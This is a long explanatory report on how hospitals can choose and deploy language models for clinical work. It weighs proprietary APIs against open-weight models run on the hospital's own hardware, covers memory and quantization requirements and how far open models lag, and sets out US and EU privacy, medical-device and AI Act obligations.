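# Choosing a language model for high-stakes clinical use: accuracy, cost, patient privacy and local deployment

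## Models, ways of running them, and clinical uses

Hospitals use large language models, programs that generate text in response to text, to search patient records, draft notes and suggest diagnoses or treatments. Suppose a physician wants a model's suggestions for a patient whose fever, weight loss and odd blood count fit no obvious disease. A useful question has to include the patient's history, scan reports and laboratory results, so the hospital must first decide where that record may go. It can send the text to a company that runs a powerful model on its own computers, or it can download a model, usually a weaker one, and run it on a machine in the building. The choice affects the quality of the answer, who else gets the record, what the service costs and how long it stays available.

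A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in passages from vast amounts of internet text, and software compares each prediction with the real word and slightly corrects the parameters. Developers then adjust the model further using human feedback on its answers, as Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. They compare the central mechanism, which weighs each word in a text against all the others, to a clinician who sees "fever" in a chart and looks for chills or a raised white cell count. A trained model can still produce a false statement (a "hallucination") as fluently as a correct one.

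A model's parameters are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and a large enough computer can run the model. Whichever computer runs it must hold the patient's text in readable form. Encryption protects the text on its way to that computer, but ordinary software has to decrypt it before the model can process it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameters (or "weights") of their proprietary Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Meta have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, under the names Kimi, Qwen and Llama. OpenAI has done both since 2025, when it released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Open-source is a stricter standard than open-weight, and its standard definition requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came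 with that account. A hospital that downloads such a model can keep the same version for years and test it as much as it likes, but it cannot check whether the training data included a published test case.

### Where the record goes

In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues distinguish three things that discussions of "local AI" often conflate: where the model runs, whether its weights are available, and how large it is. Who handles the patient record depends on where the model runs. A hospital can choose from roughly six arrangements, which differ in how exposed they leave the record.

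1. A consumer chatbot. The physician pastes the case into a public website, and the hospital has no agreement with the company behind it. ChatGPT and many similar services train on what their users type, according to *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, an account of a German university hospital that built its own alternative.

2. A vendor's API under contract. The hospital's software sends text to the vendor's computers and receives the answer. The record still leaves the hospital, but a contract limits what the vendor may do with it.

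3. A proprietary model inside the hospital's own cloud account, or inside the system that already stores its records. UW Health in Wisconsin did the latter in 2023, when it used GPT-4 within its Epic record system to help clinicians answer patients' messages. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* reports that no patient information reached OpenAI. The text stayed with a supplier that handled the records anyway.

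4. An open-weight model on rented servers. The hospital picks the model and can freeze its version, but the machine belongs to someone else.

5. An open-weight model on hospital hardware. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels runs Alibaba's Qwen3-235B this way, as Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe. The core of the system needs no outbound internet connection, though a gateway links it to administrative documents that the hospital keeps in Microsoft's cloud.

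6. The same, offline. For *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), researchers put questions to models in a secure computing environment with no outside connection. Someone has to carry every update and every new guideline into such a system by hand.

The ranking is based on how many parties handle the text, not how well each protects it. A neglected hospital server may be easier to break into than a well-run cloud service.

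A hospital that uses an open-weight model may still send its data to an outside company. *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation* compares three cloud models with a "locally deployable" Llama model of 11 billion parameters, but in the main comparison the Llama model ran on the servers of an outside company, GroqCloud. The researchers ran a further check on their own workstation. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API before it published the weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), so the statement that a hospital "uses Kimi" does not specify whether its records stay on its own servers or go to Moonshot. A proprietary model could in principle run on a hospital's server too, but vendors do not hand over the weights, as Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Local Deployment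 of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*.

A model on the hospital's own server can still leak patient data through the tools it uses. If it searches the medical literature on the web, the query may contain patient details. The Brussels team dealt with this by copying selected parts of outside sources onto its own machines and searching the copy.

### How much memory a model needs

For a hospital that wants to run a model itself, the first obstacle is usually memory. The sum is short:

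memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters (70B) then takes 140 GB of memory, or 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Measurements in *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) agree with this calculation. At 16 bits, the smaller gpt-oss model, with 20.9 billion parameters, took 41.8 GB, and Qwen3-32B took 62.5 GB. The text being processed also takes memory. With an input of about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the gpt-oss figure rose to 43.5 GB, and a thick patient file can be many times longer than that input.

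To answer quickly, a model should fit entirely in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does its arithmetic fastest. A good consumer card has 16 to 32 GB of memory, and data-centre cards such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 commonly have 80 GB.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | Consumer card with 16 GB, at 4 bits |
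| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B | 42 GB | 14 GB as released | Notebook with 16 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 140 GB | 35 GB | Two 80 GB cards at 16 bits, one at 4 bits |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8B | 234 GB | 65 GB as released | One 80 GB card |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 470 GB | 118 GB | Server with eight H200 cards, at 8 bits |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | The same server, at 8 bits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800B | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Five 288 GB cards at 4 bits, with little to spare |

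Medical researchers already plan around these limits. *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes* covers only models that fit on two 80 GB H100s, which includes 70B models with about 20 GB to spare. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* reports running its largest models at 4 bits on a single A100. Buhr and colleagues at the university hospital in Mainz ran gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b on an ordinary Hewlett Packard notebook. Models can also run from ordinary system memory instead of a GPU's, but more slowly. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) describes two commodity machines that served a 27B model this way at 4 bits, although their graphics cards could not hold it.

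*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's size as a barrier for clinics with limited computing resources. The Brussels server could hold the model, because its eight H200s have about 1,100 GB of memory in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on that server even when quantized to 4 bits.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which split most of their parameters into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time. Speed depends largely on the active count, but memory must hold all the parameters because the next token may use any block. Nahm and colleagues' hardware table lists DeepSeek V3.2 by its active parameters and puts it at 20 to 30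 GB, on a workstation with a 48 GB card. They also report that the model has more than 600 billion parameters in total, which take up over 300 GB at 4 bits, so a practice that bought the workstation for this model could not load it on the card.

### Quantization, fine-tuning and retrieval

Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits by rounding them. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so the software stores a shared scale for each small group of parameters to limit rounding errors. In the gpt-oss models, these scales bring the total to 4.25 bits per parameter.

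Sources disagree somewhat about how much the rounding reduces accuracy. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025), a study of small-business servers, reports that the saving is usually four- to eightfold, with minimal loss. Nahm and colleagues are more cautious. They expect small losses in documentation and possibly larger ones in diagnostic reasoning, and they advise practices to test the exact compressed version they plan to use. This is sound advice because a model's name often doesn't show how it was compressed. The gemma-3-12b on the Mainz notebook, for example, was compressed to roughly 3 bits, and its results apply to that version. Compression is less of a problem for the gpt-oss models because OpenAI carried out the last stage of their training with it already in place.

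Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of one task. Munim and colleagues used it to raise gpt-oss-20b's score on 207 radiology cases from 80.7% to 86.5%. A hospital that has a model's weights can fine-tune it on its own machines, so the training examples, often real patient records, stay there.

Retrieval adds information to the model's input without changing its parameters. When a Brussels physician asks a question, software first collects the patient's age, allergies, medications and chronic conditions, then adds up to 20 documents from the record until it reaches 50,000 characters. The model uses this material to answer. Retrieval lets a smaller model use facts that aren't in its parameters, and the physician can check the answer against the documents. It fails when the software leaves out a document needed to answer the question.

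### How far open weights trail

The strongest general models of late 2026 are proprietary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on an index of general ability from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models are among its main rivals. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323. Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a proprietary model first scored as high. By that measure, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

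Other estimates of the lag are longer. In May, the research group Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind, performing like GPT-5. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models two months old, while CAISI's set included unpublished tests. CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but it had committed to its set of tests in advance. Unpublished questions are also the better guide for a hospital, because its patients are not in the models' training data either.

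Kimi K3.1 Pro shows a similar spread. It beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of command-line work, 65.7% to 58.2%, but came thirteenth among all models in a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 real user sessions, according to 问舟's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). The lag also varies by skill, and is six to seven months in cybersecurity according to the studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. These results measure general ability, and a lag in coding or mathematics may not carry over to medicine.

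The headline lag also doesn't apply to most hospitals, because it describes models too large for them to run. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 two days apart in August 2025. On Epoch AI's index the open model scored 141 and the proprietary one 150, though the margins of error just overlap. That gap is slightly wider than the 8 points that have separated the best open and closed models in 2026. Scale explains it better than secrecy of weights, because the same company made both models and Epoch AI's estimates, speculative in the case of GPT-5, imply that GPT-5 used about thirteen times as much computation in training. Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A clinic with one such card should probably plan on a lag closer to a year than to Raschka's three months.

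### Clinical uses by what an error costs

Whether a lag of some months matters depends on the clinical use, because uses differ in how much harm a wrong answer can do and how easily someone can catch it.

Finding a fact in a record is the least risky use, because a physician who asks when the patient last had a colonoscopy can open the report to check. Extracting data, such as tumour stages from thousands of pathology reports, involves equally simple facts, but nobody rereads every line, so a model that misreads one common phrase can make a whole registry unreliable without anyone noticing.

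The next clinical use is drafting, which small models can attempt. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* describes editing admission notes with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 16 GB consumer graphics cards. Nakamura and colleagues warn that fluent text lowers a reader's vigilance, which weakens the safeguard of having a clinician sign the draft. The errors they name as likely to slip through are writing left for right, or grams for milligrams. Once the note is signed, such an error is part of the record that the next clinician relies on.

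A physician has no source text against which to check a proposed diagnosis and must judge it by reasoning; the truth may emerge weeks later or never. Somebody may act on a proposed treatment at once, and treatment also seems to be harder for the models than diagnosis. On the ophthalmology questions that Munim and colleagues used, every model did worse on management than on diagnosis; GPT-5.1 scored 72.5% on management and 87.2% on diagnosis. In Mainz, members of a tumour board (the meeting of specialists that decides cancer treatment) judged the two notebook models' advice on 17 real patients. They marked it as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b.

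Physicians can use the same chat window for all of these purposes, and the purposes overlap. For example, a summary that omits a finding can affect the diagnosis. Physicians seem to use the models mostly for lower-stakes tasks. In the Brussels pilot, summarising, looking things up and drafting made up over 70% of the interactions. Even on the Mainz tumour board, the only recommendation that changed did so because gemma-3-12b pointed to an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up.

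## What the law requires of patient data and of hospitals that run models

Medical researchers often give privacy as their reason for running a model themselves. Nakamura and colleagues present on-premises models as a way to ensure data security. Schuemie, Ostropolets and colleagues (2025) write in *Standardized patient profile review using large language models for case adjudication* that they "cannot transmit profiles outside the institution's firewall". Readers could easily conclude from such statements that the law bars hospitals from using proprietary models with patient data at all.

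The United States and the European Union both let an outside company process a hospital's patient records under a contract whose main contents the law prescribes. This does not cover consumer chatbots, because the hospital has no such contract with the provider. EU law also sets conditions on where the data may go, and some countries add more. Whether medical-device law also applies depends on what the tool is for. It can place heavier demands on a hospital that builds a tool from an open-weight model than on one that buys a finished product.

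### HIPAA, step by step

The main US privacy law for health records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), along with the rules the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issues under it. It binds health insurers, claims clearinghouses and any care provider that bills electronically, including practically every US hospital. It also binds their "business associates", the outside companies that handle protected health information for them. HIPAA applies when a hospital physician pastes a patient's record into a chatbot, but not when the patient does so herself.

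HHS allows a hospital to store or process protected health information with a cloud service if the hospital signs a business associate agreement with the cloud company and follows the rest of the rules. The agreement specifies what the company may do with the data and requires the company to protect it. The company is also directly liable to the government if it uses the data without authority, fails to safeguard it or fails to report a breach. It must hold its own subcontractors to the same terms. So if a hospital's record-system supplier sends patient text to a model on a third company's computers, the hospital needs an agreement with the supplier, and the supplier needs one with the third company.

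HIPAA's duties apply to a cloud company even if it cannot read the data it holds, as Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* explains. A hospital that puts an open-weight model such as Qwen or gpt-oss on a rented server therefore needs an agreement with the server's owner, just as it would need one with OpenAI to use GPT. Regulators have acted on a missing agreement alone. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with a health institution that had stored data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company without signing one.

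HIPAA also requires the hospital and the vendor to each analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the records, then put safeguards in place. HHS does not endorse or require particular types of technology, so a hospital need not run models locally to comply. Local deployment removes the need for a contract with the developer of the weights, who never receives the records, but it leaves the hospital responsible for access controls, audit logs, backups and repairs. The stored prompts and answers are protected health information, so a contractor who can see them while servicing the machine needs an agreement too.

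These security rules may become stricter. In January 2025 HHS proposed to make encryption and multi-factor login compulsory with few exceptions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS has since moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rulemaking as a long-term action. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the new date is an estimate and that the existing rule applies in the meantime. A server bought now will probably still be in use when any new rule arrives.

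HIPAA also limits a hospital's use or disclosure of patient records to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The rule exempts disclosures to a care provider for treatment, so one physician can send another the whole chart. A model vendor is not a care provider, so the exemption may not cover disclosures to it. On a cautious reading, a prompt should contain only the information needed to answer the question. Retrieving only the relevant documents fits that reading better than pasting in twenty years of notes.

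HIPAA is a minimum. State laws can be stricter, and separate federal rules protect records of treatment for substance use.

### Two routes to de-identification

A hospital needs no agreement to send text that no longer counts as protected health information. HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify text.

Under the first method, "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, every part of a date except the year, ages over 89, and places smaller than a state. It may keep the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. A physician could describe the patient with fever and weight loss under these rules by giving an age and writing "three weeks before admission" instead of a date.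 But if the patient is the only astronaut in the state, a note that includes the job would not meet the standard, even with every listed identifier removed.

The second route is expert determination, in which a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasoning. The expert can allow details that the checklist forbids, such as exact dates. This route suits a research dataset much better than a clinician's urgent question.

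Both routes are harder with free text than with a spreadsheet, because an identifier can appear anywhere in a note. Software can miss some identifiers, and the law makes no general allowance for a missed name.

### What "locally hosted" can mean

Schuemie's team worked under a real restriction, which they met by using four models they describe as "locally hosted". They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a Microsoft Azure service, and ran Llama-2 on a rented Amazon machine with four Nvidia graphics processors. The team treats a cloud service inside the institution's security boundary as part of the institution, and they mention that many commercial models come with such "within-firewall" options.

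That may be good security practice, but an Azure or Amazon account is legally an outside service, and a hospital needs an agreement with Microsoft or Amazon to keep identifiable records there. A hospital cannot install GPT-4 in its own server room, though a reader who sees "GPT-4, hosted locally" in an abstract could conclude that it can.

### Health data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data, one of its "special categories", unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical diagnosis and care by people bound to professional secrecy, so a hospital does not normally need a patient's consent to use software in treating them. The hospital also needs a legal basis under Article 6, which for a public hospital is usually its public task.

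The hospital is the "controller", because it decides why and how to process the data. A company that runs a model for it is a "processor". Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the hospital's documented instructions, keeps the data confidential, engages other companies only with the hospital's authorisation, and deletes or returns all of the data when the service ends. A vendor that trained its next model on the prompts for its own benefit would become a controller for that use and would need its own exception under Article 9, which would be hard to find.

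A controller must also assess the impact on the people concerned before processing health data on a large scale. This duty applies whether the model runs on the hospital's own hardware or through an API. The regulation's preamble exempts individual physicians, whose practices do not count as large-scale.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, which could include those a model makes alone. If the decisions use health data, it allows them only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law. Having a clinician sign off on the model's output may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it.

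Removing identifiers is also less likely to satisfy European law. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Text that passes the American checklist often remains "pseudonymised", because the hospital still has the chart and can match the two. The Court of Justice softened this somewhat in September 2025, in a dispute between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board. It ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The hospital must still meet its own duties, including telling patients who receives their data.

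The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its records and shares it with another hospital may therefore be sharing patient data.

### Transfers and the reach of US authorities

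When data leave the EU, or when someone outside it can read them remotely, the hospital needs a legal route for the transfer. The two main routes to the United States are the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and standard contractual clauses. The European Commission decided in July 2023 that American companies certified under the Framework protect data adequately. For other companies, the parties can sign the clauses and assess whether US law would stop the recipient from complying with them. The Court of Justice struck down the Framework's two predecessors. The EU's General Court upheld the Framework in September 2025 against a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who then appealed. A hospital that relies on the Framework should therefore have the clauses ready as well.

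Keeping the data in Frankfurt or Paris removes much of the transfer problem, but US authorities may still be able to obtain them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its possession, custody or control when it receives a valid order, wherever the data are stored. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is not in itself sufficient grounds for handing over data, so a provider can face conflicting duties. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

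The law doesn't forbid European hospitals to use American cloud companies, and many do. Encryption with keys that only the hospital holds protects stored files but not prompts. Short retention periods help more, because a provider cannot hand over text it has deleted. A hospital that finds the remaining risk of disclosure unacceptable can address it by changing who operates the computer. Running an open-weight model with a purely European host would serve this purpose as well as running it in the hospital's own building.

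### Stricter national rules and the European Health Data Space

France requires any company that hosts health records for a care provider to be certified. Since May 2026, the current version of this *hébergeur de données de santé* scheme has required all certified hosts to store the data within the European Economic Area and to disclose any exposure to foreign laws. Large American cloud companies have obtained the certificate. A hospital that hosts its own patients' records does not need one.

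In Germany, section 393 of Book V of the Social Code applies to providers in the statutory health system and the companies that process data for them. They may process health data in a cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EU or an equivalent state, or in a country with a European Commission adequacy decision. The processing company needs an establishment in Germany, and the service needs a C5 security attestation. The same model can meet these requirements when offered through a large cloud company but fail them when offered through its vendor's ordinary API.

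The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will matter most to hospitals that want to train or test models on records from elsewhere. From March 2029, public bodies will grant permits for such "secondary use", which includes training and evaluating algorithms. Permit holders will work in secure processing environments and can take out only non-personal data. Finland already has such a national system. A prompt sent from inside one of these environments to an outside API would carry patient-level data out, so researchers will need a model that runs inside, which in practice favours models with open weights.

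### What the vendors offer

All four large US vendors offer hospitals terms that differ sharply from those for their consumer products. The terms described here date from 2025 and early 2026, and the vendors revise them often.

OpenAI and Anthropic will sign business associate agreements for eligible services, and in January 2026 each launched a product line for health institutions. Microsoft includes its agreement in its standard terms for customers that HIPAA covers. Google offers one for Google Cloud, including the platform through which it sells Gemini. None of these agreements covers free personal accounts.

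Under their business terms, the four vendors did not train their general models on customers' prompts unless the customer agreed. Google's unpaid developer tier was an exception that a clinician could overlook, because Google could use what people typed there to improve its products. Retention is the term to negotiate. Vendors typically kept prompts for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and human reviewers could read some of them. Approved customers could arrange for the vendor to store nothing, but some features, such as stored files, did not work then.

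Where patient data goes depends on the deployment settings as well as the contract. Microsoft sold the same OpenAI models in "global", "data zone" and regional versions. A global deployment could process a prompt in any country where Microsoft ran the model, even when stored data stayed in Europe. OpenAI introduced European data residency for eligible business customers in February 2025. A hospital should check where the vendor processes text as well as where it stores it.

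A vendor's terms of use can also restrict clinical use. Google Cloud's 2025 terms for generative AI prohibited use "for clinical purposes" but allowed administrative tasks and non-clinical research. So a hospital could have a valid privacy agreement and still breach its contract by asking the model for a diagnosis. OpenAI barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was involved, and Anthropic required a qualified person to review such output.

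Open-weight models also come with licences. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3 were released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 don't give companies based in the EU rights to the versions that can read images, and its Llama 4 terms have the same restriction. A hospital based in the EU can download those models but has no licence to run them, even on a secure server.

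### When decision support is a medical device in the United States

A lawful data arrangement does not settle whether a hospital may use the answer in care. In the United States that depends partly on whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the definition in 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of the criteria that FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

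1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

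Small changes in input or urgency can move a tool across the line, as pairs of examples in the guidance show.

| Outside active FDA oversight, if the other criteria hold | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms |
| Draft summary of a radiologist's written findings, with a suggested diagnosis | The same tool, if it also reads the scan |
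| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Follow-up options based on laboratory glucose results | Warnings based on a continuous glucose monitor |

A text model that suggests causes for three weeks of fever and weight loss can therefore stay outside active regulation. A model that monitors the same record and alerts clinicians to possible sepsis is a device, because a clinician responding to an emergency has no time to check its reasoning. FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which increases under time pressure. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, although FDA has separate policies on when it enforces the rules for such products.

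In January 2026, FDA relaxed its position on software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the agency's 2022 guidance added limits with no clear basis in the statute. FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a case in which the alternative diagnoses are "highly improbable". This test is awkward for a language model because the model itself narrows the list for each patient. If it wrongly drops the true diagnosis, it also falls outside the policy. The policy is not binding, and FDA can change it.

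The fourth criterion looks like the hardest for language models to meet. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, what data it relied on, and how it performed in clinical studies. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because the physician cannot learn enough about the training data or see which variables drove the advice. Most general models would have trouble meeting that standard, including the leading open-weight models, whose developers have not documented their training data either. A system that retrieves a dated guideline, quotes the relevant passage and shows how it applies to the patient has a better case for meeting the criterion, because the physician can check the guideline without understanding the model. FDA accepts alternative approaches, but it has not said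 that citations alone are enough.

By autumn 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told the publication that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". In August the agency published a discussion paper on how to assess these tools. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. By early November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported hundreds of comments on the agency's approach.

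Under one idea in the discussion paper, the developer of a general model could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about it in a "master file", which the agency would consult when another company builds a device on the model. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The idea affects the choice of model because a proprietary vendor that sells to device companies has a commercial reason to file, while a developer that gives its weights away may have less.

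### Hospitals that build their own tools in the United States

Whether a language model is a medical device depends on its intended use. GPT and Qwen are not medical devices merely because a physician could ask them about a patient. But a hospital that takes a general model, adds instructions and retrieval, and presents the result to its staff as a diagnostic aid has given it a medical use, and the hospital may then be the device's manufacturer.

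US law is unsettled on how medical device rules apply to hospitals that build or adapt AI models. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice" from registering as manufacturers. The usual premarket notification applies to those who must register, so the exemption can remove that duty too. The exemption fits a dermatologist who adapts a model for her own clinic, but it is much less clear whether it fits a hospital corporation that gives a tool to 3,000 physicians. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* contrasts federal power over interstate commerce, which it describes as "broad, not very intuitive, and ever-expanding", with the states' authority over medical practice. JD Supra's *Top Four FDA Compliance Issues for Hospitals and Health Systems* is more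 cautious, saying that building or deploying AI tools still triggers existing device obligations.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Under current health-IT rules, a supplier of certified record software must disclose the purpose, logic and inputs of the AI tools it provides, but this duty does not cover tools a hospital develops internally, according to HIT Consultant.

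Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. By that argument, a hospital that builds its own tool would be responsible for it as the developer. Until the law is clearer, the safest course for such a hospital is to design the tool to meet all four criteria and keep its validation records.

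### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

The EU has no equivalent of the four-part American exclusion. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment of individual patients. Software that only performs simple storage or search is not a device. FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among the functions that can fall outside the definition of a device. But in the Snitem case of 2017, decided under an earlier EU directive, the Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect interactions and excessive doses is a device.

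The regulation's Rule 11 then sets the risk class. Software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A commercial manufacturer needs an independent "notified body" to assess any product in class IIa or above. A diagnostic assistant for hospital inpatients could easily be classified above IIa.

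A hospital that builds its own tool can avoid the notified body under Article 5(5), the exemption for devices made and used within one health institution. The conditions are demanding:

- The tool must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The hospital needs a quality management system and documentation of the design, manufacture and performance.
- It must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
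- It must publish a declaration about the device and review experience from clinical use.
- It may not transfer the tool to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

The third condition becomes harder to meet as certified commercial products appear. Under the last condition, two independent hospitals cannot simply share a tool. A hospital can keep the documentation accurate more easily with a frozen local model than with an API model that the vendor can replace, although Article 5(5) does not mention open weights.

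The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess it. This includes commercial decision-support software in class IIa or above. As Article 6 is worded, a tool under the in-house exemption is not high-risk under this rule, because no notified body assesses it. Systems for triaging emergency patients are listed separately as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. A hospital that only uses such a system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

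The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed easing Rule 11 and removing medical devices from the direct scope of most high-risk duties. A hospital planning a purchase should check which of these proposals have become law. The duty to give staff adequate AI training has applied since February 2025.

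Fine-tuning almost never turns a hospital into a regulated developer of general-purpose AI. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. A hospital adapting a model to its discharge letters will use a tiny fraction of that. It can still become the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose that makes the system high-risk.

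The table combines the privacy rules for each arrangement with the device rules, which apply to all of them.

| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Unlawful with protected health information; lawful with properly de-identified text | Unlawful in practice with patient data, for want of a processor contract; anonymous text only |
| Vendor's API under contract | Lawful with a business associate agreement, risk analysis and a limited prompt | Lawful with a processor contract, an impact assessment for large-scale use and a valid route for any transfer; French and German hosting rules may exclude some services |
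| Proprietary model in the hospital's cloud account or record system | Lawful on the same conditions, with agreements along the whole chain of suppliers | Lawful on the same conditions; regional processing limits transfers, but a US provider remains subject to US orders |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Lawful with a business associate agreement with the server's owner | Lawful with a processor contract with the host and an impact assessment; national hosting rules apply |
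| Open-weight model on hospital hardware | Lawful without an agreement with the model's developer; full security duties stay with the hospital | Lawful with an impact assessment for large-scale use and a licence valid in the EU; no transfer unless outside tools or contractors see the data |
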